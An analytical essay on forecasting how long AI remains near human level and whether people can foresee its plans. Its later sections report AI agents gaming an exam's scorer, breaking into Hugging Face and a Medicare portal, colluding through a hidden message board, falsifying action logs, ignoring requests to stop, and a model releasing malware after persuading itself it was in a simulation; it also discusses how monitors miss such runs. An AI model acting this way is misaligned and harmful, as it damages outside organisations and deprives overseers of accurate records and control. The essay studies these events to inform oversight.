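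Fithian's result suggests that some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 came from crossing an easy stretch, since METR estimated the original GPT-4's time horizon at only 3.5 minutes. It does not show that growth will slow, because the best systems passed the easy stretch some time ago and have kept improving. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January results, does predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, for a different reason. Part of the recent speed came from companies devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share can't grow as quickly once it is large.

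### Why time horizons say little about strategy

Even an accurate forecast of time horizons would not show when AI will far surpass people at strategy. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can mostly be scored by a program, unlike most negotiations and political campaigns. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

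The professionals METR times also have little background knowledge of each project, like a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced diplomat's most valuable knowledge might be which ministers distrust each other, and METR deliberately leaves out that kind of context.

Horizons differ greatly even between well-defined kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

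If horizons grow at similar rates in different fields, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Nobody has measured a horizon for strategy, so we don't know how far it lags software, if at all. If it does lag, AI would reach near-human level at strategy later than at research, but would not necessarily stay there longer.

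METR's newer tests give some reason to expect AI progress to lag on tasks where success is hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated time horizon plot in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

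AI may be further behind at work than the tests imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI, and concludes that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart implies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predict. This is some of the best evidence for a longer near-human period, but it covers only a few months, and Anthropic, which METR thinks has accelerated sharply, has not released comparable data.

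### Whether AI research feeds on itself

These calculations all assume a steady rate. If better AI speeds up AI research, the doublings could come faster and faster. Christiano expects this to start gently, because AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback can change abruptly even when its causes change smoothly. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, but keeps growing if it causes 1.001.

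Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into something that can be estimated. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In their simplest version, the answer is when

r × a × c > 1

where r is how much algorithms improve in the long run when research effort grows, a is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another.

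Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Estimates based on the Epoch index put c at about 6.5, with capability defined as the exponential of the index. The condition therefore requires a to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

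Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. The product r × a × c is about 9/15, or 0.6. If researchers and computing power kept growing at a constant rate, feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without feedback. Progress would settle at that higher speed rather than keep accelerating, but a near-human period of two years could shrink to less than one.

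The estimates are very rough. In a July note, two of the paper's contributors wrote for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for bottlenecks was not overwhelming. AI agents might lack the judgement to choose good experiments, for instance, or companies might run short of the computing power to carry them out. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms that matter. If a piece of software already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect engineer can only double its speed, so progress would come in spurts.

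Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility that matters more for strategy. The abilities that speed up AI research may be narrow, such as making a program run faster, while broader abilities improve at the old rate. AI could then accelerate its own development without becoming a better politician or general any sooner. This is a more extreme form of Christiano's ordering. But the two kinds of ability overlap, and gains in narrow abilities might eventually improve the broader ones.

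### The evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, criticised one of the company's risk reports for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence, and for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. In a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July systems was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

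METR reported the twofold speed-up in November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the underlying figure. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

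The result depends on systems that outsiders can't use. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's published estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. The lack of internal models in the public Epoch scores may explain why those scores show no such acceleration, although one company can also speed up without moving the industry's frontier as much.

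Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. It adds that METR had little confidence in its conclusion that no major bottleneck would stop progress over the following 12 months, and that METR's view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

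METR's estimate is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because a doubling of speed is less than the 2.5-fold increase that feedback of strength 0.6 would eventually produce. The doubling therefore does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining, but it makes a short near-human period more likely. Greenblatt, who had doubted MIRI's claims about speed, had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast with AI's help.

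### Forecasts of the near-human period

Some forecasters expect the feedback to become very strong once AI fully automates AI research. Forethought's paper on a software intelligence explosion gives about a 60 percent chance that better algorithms alone, with no added hardware, would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would produce more than ten. Three years of progress at the four-month rate is nine doublings of the time horizon, a 512-fold increase. At that pace, AI would cross even the generous widths in the table above in about a year.

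In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, companies first automate coding, then build AI that matches their best researchers at every part of the job, then AI that is far better than those researchers, and finally superintelligence. The first step comes in March 2027 and the last at the end of that year, so the near-human period lasts about nine months. The scenario shows how quickly the steps could follow one another if each greatly speeds up the next, but it is only one path among many. The group also relies on METR's horizons, which it called "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If Naam is right about real work, the first step will come late, and the later ones may be slower too.

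Amodei has moved closer to the fast view. He wrote in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That term can mean anything from AI helping at all with AI research, which has clearly begun, to AI designing its successors with no human involvement, which had not happened by late 2026. METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part in research.

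These forecasts and measurements make a near-human period of one to three years more plausible than one of ten years. A period of a few months would require much stronger feedback than any observed so far, and a much longer one would require bottlenecks that METR looked for and did not find. The range of plausible lengths is wider for strategy, because almost all the evidence comes from software and research.

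### A pace that people partly choose

How long AI stays near human level also depends on what companies and governments decide. In his essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it.

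Companies had already shown that they could stop some of their work. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

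The early pauses were short. Two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month doubling time, and METR found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic in an investigation from August to October, which included the company's own pause. A slowdown would have to last much longer, or cover many companies, to add a year to the near-human period.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. If it stops training stronger systems but keeps using the ones it has, its staff gain more experience with AI near human level. If it only delays a release, its own researchers may keep building better systems while everyone else studies older ones. The models behind METR's November estimate finished training between July and October and were still unreleased, so people outside Anthropic were trying to learn about near-human AI from systems that the company had already surpassed.

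## The reply that even a small lead makes plans hard to foresee

If AI stays near human level for a year or more, people will have time to study systems only slightly better than they are. The third premise is that people can foresee what kinds of plans such systems will make. One reply is that even a small lead makes those plans hard to foresee, so the extra time would help less than it seems.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a small lead is enough for a catastrophe. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that their concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Their best guess is that AI will cross thresholds rather than plateau on its way to superintelligence, but they call this "just a guess" and say their arguments don't need it. In a story in the book, an AI called Sable causes a catastrophe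 without being far above human level. They wrote it that way partly to show that a hostile AI could be extremely dangerous without quickly becoming superintelligent.

That point is about danger rather than predictability. Karnofsky thought his human-level systems might win even though he could list their plans in advance. To show that a small lead makes plans hard to foresee, one also has to explain why a slightly better planner would keep choosing plans that people had not thought of.

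### Missed options

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI planner weighs 100 options and picks the best, while an observer trying to predict it thinks of only 90 of them. If the best option is equally likely to be any of the 100, the observer misses it 10 percent of the time. But a long plan involves many decisions. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one surprise in n decisions is

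1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 88 percent for 20 decisions. The table gives the same probability for other observers and other numbers of decisions.

| Options the observer thinks of | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 99 percent | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any surprise in 20 decisions below 5 percent, the observer would have to think of about 99.7 percent of the options. An observer slightly worse than the planner is unlikely to manage that.

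But an equally capable observer can't foresee every decision either. Suppose the planner and the observer each think of 90 options, chosen at random from the same 100. The planner picks the best of its own 90, and the observer will have missed that option 10 percent of the time. In this model, then, foreseeing every particular decision is hard whatever the gap. A lead mainly changes who benefits. If the AI thinks of everything the person does plus ten more options, only the AI can surprise the other.

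The 88 percent figure also depends on each overlooked option being as likely to be the best as any other. People tend to think of good options first, and doing so is a large part of planning well. If each of the ten overlooked options is only a fifth as likely to be the best as each of the other 90, the observer overlooks the best option in 2/92, or about 2 percent, of decisions. The chance of a surprise in 20 decisions then falls to 36 percent.

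Defence has the opposite effect, because once defenders have blocked the 90 options they thought of, any plan that succeeds must use one of the ten they missed. Every successful plan will then be a surprise, even though their list is as good as before, so judging their foresight only by the attacks that got through would underestimate it. The defenders may still be much safer, because the ten remaining options could be slow, expensive or useless.

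Misses may not be independent either. An observer who doesn't understand some piece of software may overlook every option that involves it. In the extreme case, the observer has a 10 percent chance of missing all 20 decisions and a 90 percent chance of missing none. The expected number of surprises is still two, as it would be with independent misses, but people would probably see nothing wrong until their predictions failed completely. An observer can also learn from each surprise by adding the option to the list, provided that the surprise does little damage.

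### Plans that need the same few things

The best answer to this model is that the observer doesn't need to list every option. Many plans require the same few things, such as money, computing power and access to other people's systems. Arbital notes that people may be surer of an agent's instrumental strategies, the intermediate steps that serve its goal, than of the goal itself. For example, a company can protect its passwords without knowing what an AI would do with them.

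The model can include this. Sort the 100 options into ten kinds, with ten options in each, according to the resource that each option needs. The observer foresees a plan in kind if they have thought of at least one option of that kind. They will fail only if they have overlooked all ten. If the ten overlooked options are a random selection from the 100, the chance that they make up one entire kind is

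10 / C(100, 10)

where C(100, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten options from 100, about 17 trillion. The chance is less than one in a trillion. An observer who overlooks a tenth of the options would foresee practically every plan in kind.

Suppose instead that all ten overlooked options are of the same kind, because they depend on something the observer has never heard of. The observer has still thought of 90 of the 100 options, but now fails to foresee even the kind of plan 10 percent of the time. The chance of at least one such failure in 20 decisions is again 88 percent.

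The gap is the same size in both cases, so the different results depend on whether we assume the options people overlook are scattered among kinds they know or concentrated in a kind they don't. For strategic plans, scattering seems more likely while AI is near human level. Armies, companies and criminals have competed for the same resources for centuries, so they are unlikely to have missed an entire kind of resource that a slightly better strategist would notice. New science is less reassuring, because a discovery can create a kind of option that nobody could have listed beforehand.

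Very broad kinds of plan, such as gathering resources, are too vague to act on and also hard to distinguish from honest work. An agent doing ordinary research also uses computing power, downloads software and asks for data. Monitoring resource use will therefore produce many false alarms, and people who have seen enough of those may ignore a real one.

### One skill far above the rest

A system with a modest average lead over experts can also be far ahead of them in one skill. Suppose experts score 100 on each of ten skills. An AI that scores 100 on nine of them and 300 on the tenth averages 120. Anyone who relied on that average would badly underestimate what the AI could do with its best skill.

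Something like this happened with hacking in 2026. Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities had been rising fairly steadily. But Epoch reported in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend when only hacking tests were combined. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network. The institute estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days.

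If an AI system's skills are uneven, the kind of plan it will choose may be easier to predict. A system that is much better at hacking than at negotiating or waiting will tend to solve problems by hacking, including problems that a person would solve by asking someone. Observers who know about this skill can expect a plan that involves hacking, but they will find the steps much harder to foresee, because hacking is where they are furthest behind the system.

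### The breach of Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 offer a rough test of this reply, because AI agents did things their developers had not intended. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking exam, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, many found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

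OpenAI let three outside investigators read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the exam's answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make it accept answers they had not earned.

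This was reward hacking, in which a system gets the reward for a task in a way its developers did not intend. People had predicted it and had already seen it many times. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) described a model that was given a broken hacking exercise, gained access to the computer running the test, and got the answer from there. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign but noted that it had elements of power-seeking, because the model had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more resources. Much of what happened in 2026 fits the same description on a far larger scale.

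There were also more recent warnings about the models themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that every leading model in a UK AI Security Institute study published that July had cheated on hacking tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the breach a natural result of what people already knew, that AI systems cheat on tests and had become extremely good at hacking. It adds that *AI 2027* had predicted the underlying problem by forecasting that training on long tasks would give AI goals based on succeeding at them.

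OpenAI could even have known which parts of the exam to watch, just by predicting that agents would cheat when stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the exam but 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

The cooperation was more surprising. Karnofsky had imagined AI systems working together to overthrow humanity, but here hundreds of agents with separate assignments started helping one another cheat on a test. Some risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments because the results might be useful to the group. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating carried over from training in which it had taught agents to work in teams. Agents had also falsified part of their action logs in about 7 percent of the records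 Wijk and colleagues examined, though always on a small scale.

Everyone recognised afterwards that the agents had cheated, but it took weeks of work on their written reasoning to establish what they were trying to achieve. Astral Codex Ten, writing before the investigators had published, thought the agents were looking for the exam's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for answers at the start.

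### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

On 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia could not get some of the data it wanted, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

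Getting round an obstacle to finish a task is the same kind of behaviour OpenAI had described in 2024, but the setting was different. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were taking a hacking exam, which suggested hacking, while the Medicare agent had an ordinary research assignment. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking for answers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Someone who expected reward hacking only in tests would not have predicted this case.

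OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the exercises. The models treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise.

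Claude mostly did what Anthropic had asked, but to the wrong targets, and it used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Karnofsky's list of hostile plans doesn't cover this, because the models had no such plan. An engineer would be more likely to foresee it than someone studying AI motives, since checking that a test is really disconnected is an ordinary precaution.

Anthropic was surprised by how some of the models interpreted the evidence. Mythos 5 recognised that releasing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and released the software. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company the model did not know existed. The model then used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. An observer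 could not have predicted that target by reasoning about the model's goals, because the model hadn't chosen it.

### Inattention and cunning

The developers took a long time to notice these episodes. The table shows how long after the start of each episode the developer discovered it. For the Hugging Face episode, the discovery date is 20 July, when OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

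| Episode | Began | Developer found out | Time between | Did the organisation that the AI entered notice first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave messages for one another | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days | Does not apply |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | No |
| Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | April | 24 July | About three months | No, for the two organisations Anthropic could reach |

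OpenAI could have known more than the 69 days suggest. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. But the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They accidentally removed it while rebuilding the service that hosted it. After they restarted the tests, the agents built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

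OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

The Australian government was slow too. Its systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and OpenAI did not tell it until 10 September, 83 days later. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took another day and a half to notice OpenAI's email. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach.

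In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the Hugging Face breach on neglect of "very basic engineering practices". She thinks talk of machines going rogue suits OpenAI because it shifts responsibility to the models while making them look powerful. OpenAI later said the agents had also obtained login details for four accounts on other services. A Georgetown researcher said someone had left several of those accounts unsecured, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

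The agents' conduct supports this reading, because they did not act like good strategists. Early in July, they made so many requests that they crashed the service they were using to communicate, which drew the attention of OpenAI's security staff. Some of them interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to stop. They also attacked Hugging Face, attracting the attention of its security team, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

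But inattention was only part of the cause. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown security flaws in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI says it had tested the barriers the agents got through. More careful staff might have stopped the agents sooner, but they could not have repaired flaws nobody knew about. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that people had run tests like OpenAI's for years and that the difference now was the models' ability. The same carelessness would probably have done little harm with the models of 2024.

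Finding the few bad runs among many harmless ones is also harder than it looks in hindsight. Anthropic found six runs that had affected real organisations among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, it would produce about 141 false alarms along with the six real ones. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour.

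The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the term "normal accident" for an accident that a complicated system will eventually produce because its parts interact in ways nobody anticipated. People can expect such accidents without knowing which combination of small failures will cause the next one.

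These explanations are compatible. The agents' technical skill explains how they escaped OpenAI's barriers, and inattention explains why they could continue for so long. Neither explanation requires superhuman strategy. People could have foreseen the general kind of incident OpenAI had twice from published work, although the cooperation between agents went beyond what most of that work described. But nobody at OpenAI had turned the general prediction into an effective alarm. Even if the third premise is true of what people could foresee, that foresight gives little protection if the people running the systems don't use it.

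### Only surprises make the news

These incidents are a biased sample. Newspapers seldom report it when a routine safeguard stops an agent from using a familiar trick. The famous cases are those that got past the safeguards, so AI seems to surprise its developers more often than it does. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count shows that the Hugging Face breach was not unique, but not how many attempts failed or how many agents never tried.

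Hindsight creates another bias. Many people have published predictions of AI misbehaviour, and with enough predictions at least one will resemble whatever happens. Astral Codex Ten and Epoch AI both called the Hugging Face breach unsurprising, but they did so after it had happened. Epoch has the better evidence, because the hacking tests it cites had already shown what the models could do. Even so, Epoch said the exact details would have been hard to predict.

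A fairer test would fix the list of expected behaviours in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the 2026 incidents with a set of warning signs for loss of control and finds several of them, including deception and acquiring resources without authorisation. To measure foresight, researchers would also have to count the warning signs that never appeared and the behaviours that no sign covered. Anthropic's review comes closer because it gives the total number of runs, but Anthropic was looking specifically for cases in which Claude had reached the internet.

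Successful concealment would bias the sample in the opposite direction. Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale falsification of logs, but they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. They also say that their data left out a small part of the activity of the agents they were investigating. Those agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but the methods they were developing would also have altered the records that human investigators read. If an agent had used such methods to hide an entire plan, that plan would probably be missing from the evidence, however foreseeable it was.

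## The reply that speed and numbers leave people too little time to foresee

Developers may miss warning signs because there is too much to watch. If cheap AI labour multiplies a field's output by 16, as in the earlier calculation, and the number of people checking the work stays the same, each result gets a sixteenth as much attention as before. This creates a tension in Christiano's argument, because he expects speed and low cost to make AI transformative while it is still near human level, but the same advantages make it hard for people to follow what the AI is doing.

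A plan that people had no time to foresee is different from one that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose an AI system were stopped just before it acted, and a team of experts had as many months as they liked to work out what it would do. If they predicted the right kind of plan, the only problem was time, and more reviewers or a slower system would have solved it. If the plan depended on a scientific discovery that none of them knew about, extra months might not help. Vinge's argument is about systems whose plans such a team would fail to predict, whereas speed and numbers can cause surprises even if the team would always succeed.

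### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

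Speed and collective superintelligence don't require quality superintelligence. A competent engineer running a thousand times as fast would have only the ideas that a competent engineer could have with enough time. A hundred thousand copies of that engineer could rewrite a country's software even if none were cleverer than the people they replaced. Since the capability gap doesn't include speed or numbers, a system can be modestly superhuman and still be a superintelligence in two of Bostrom's senses.

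Extra time does improve decisions. A chess player with an hour for each move will usually beat an equally good player who has only a minute. The loser may feel outclassed, but could go through the game afterwards and understand how they lost.

A system with a serial speed 50 times a person's does 50 weeks of thinking during a one-week review. If a board meets once a month, the system does more than four years of thinking between meetings. It may have replaced the plan several times before the reviewers finish.

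This happens only if the developer doesn't pause the system. A system that does a year of thinking in a week also gets only a week of news in that time. Thinking faster doesn't let it find out any sooner how a customer or a rival government has reacted.

### How fast AI worked in 2026

Published examples of AI's speed often mix serial speed with the number of AIs working at once. In one of the cleaner examples, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast as a person. But Anthropic chose the example and estimated the human time, so the example doesn't show how fast Claude usually is.

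A much larger project used many copies of Claude. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using them to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, so by that estimate the project finished about 33 times as fast.

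At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Three engineers working for 250 days put in 750 days of work, while 64 agents working for 11 days put in 704. On these figures, an agent did about as much in a day as an engineer. The comparison is rough, because the agents worked day and night, there were often fewer than 64 of them, and many were reviewing the others' work. Still, it suggests that most of the speed came from having many agents.

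The 64 agents produced 690 million tokens of output, or about 11 per second each. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, each agent wrote roughly 500 words a minute, about twice as fast as most people read. One person would need about 18 years of full-time work to read all of it. The agents' writing speed may be quite different from their thinking speed, because a model might need a thousand words of reasoning to work out something that a person sees at a glance.

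Anthropic runs AI on a larger scale. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. Spending ten seconds on each would have occupied about 17,000 people full time that month.

### What happened to human review

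The best evidence on how people cope with this much AI work comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

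Output per developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

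The percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. On that scale, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People were still reviewing more than before, since the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests the company accepted went from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The remaining human reviewers still paid attention, since AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review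 to acceptance.

These results are evidence against the most alarming view of the review bottleneck, though He and colleagues warn that their measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI. The more serious limitation for predicting AI is that a program can work well while doing something its owners don't know about, and anyone hiding a harmful change would make sure that nobody had a reason to undo it.

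Academic publishing may be heading toward the same shortage of human attention. In the opinion paper *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI eventually to both write and review the papers.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano would answer the shortage of time with his claim that checking work is much easier than producing it. For example, anyone can check a solved sudoku in a minute, even if solving it took an hour.

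The benefit of easier checking depends on how long checking takes compared with producing the work. If checking takes a tenth as long as a human would need to produce the work, one person can keep up with ten producers working at human speed. A single producer working 50 times as fast needs five checkers, and 64 of them need 320. Easier checking therefore lets people supervise more AI, but only up to a point, unless they automate some of the checks.

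Sumner could do this because Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million individual checks. The checks recorded what people had already decided the program should do, and a computer could run them on the new version as often as necessary. He also read much of the code himself, and two AI reviewers checked each change before the agents committed it. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which his team later fixed. In one of them, an instruction looked almost identical in both languages, but in the new language it was left out of the version that users received. An expert with enough time could have spotted this, so people missed it through inattention, not because they couldn't have understood it.

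Translating a program is unusually easy to check because the old version shows what the new one should do, but a political strategy has no old version to compare it with. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also lists problems that checking might not solve. An AI might tamper with sensors in a way that people could not recognise even if they studied the proposed actions for a very long time. Some harmful actions might have no consequences that people could understand until many years later.

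Testing whether work does what people want is also easier than making sure it does nothing else. To rule out other effects, reviewers have to think of what else the work might do, and they may again overlook some possibilities.

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q audits without an error before anyone stops reviewing a kind of task, where q is the highest error rate they would accept. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when n is 3/q. A company willing to accept one error in a thousand would need about 3,000 clean audits. Sampling works for common mistakes, but a hostile plan might need only one harmful decision in a billion, and ruling out an error rate that low would take about three billion clean audits.

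### Whether an AI's summary counts as foresight

People can also have AI read the work and tell them what matters. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports trials at two computer science conferences in which a Google tool reviewed authors' papers. About 92 percent of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35 percent of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The AI pointed out possible gaps, which authors who knew the subject could then check.

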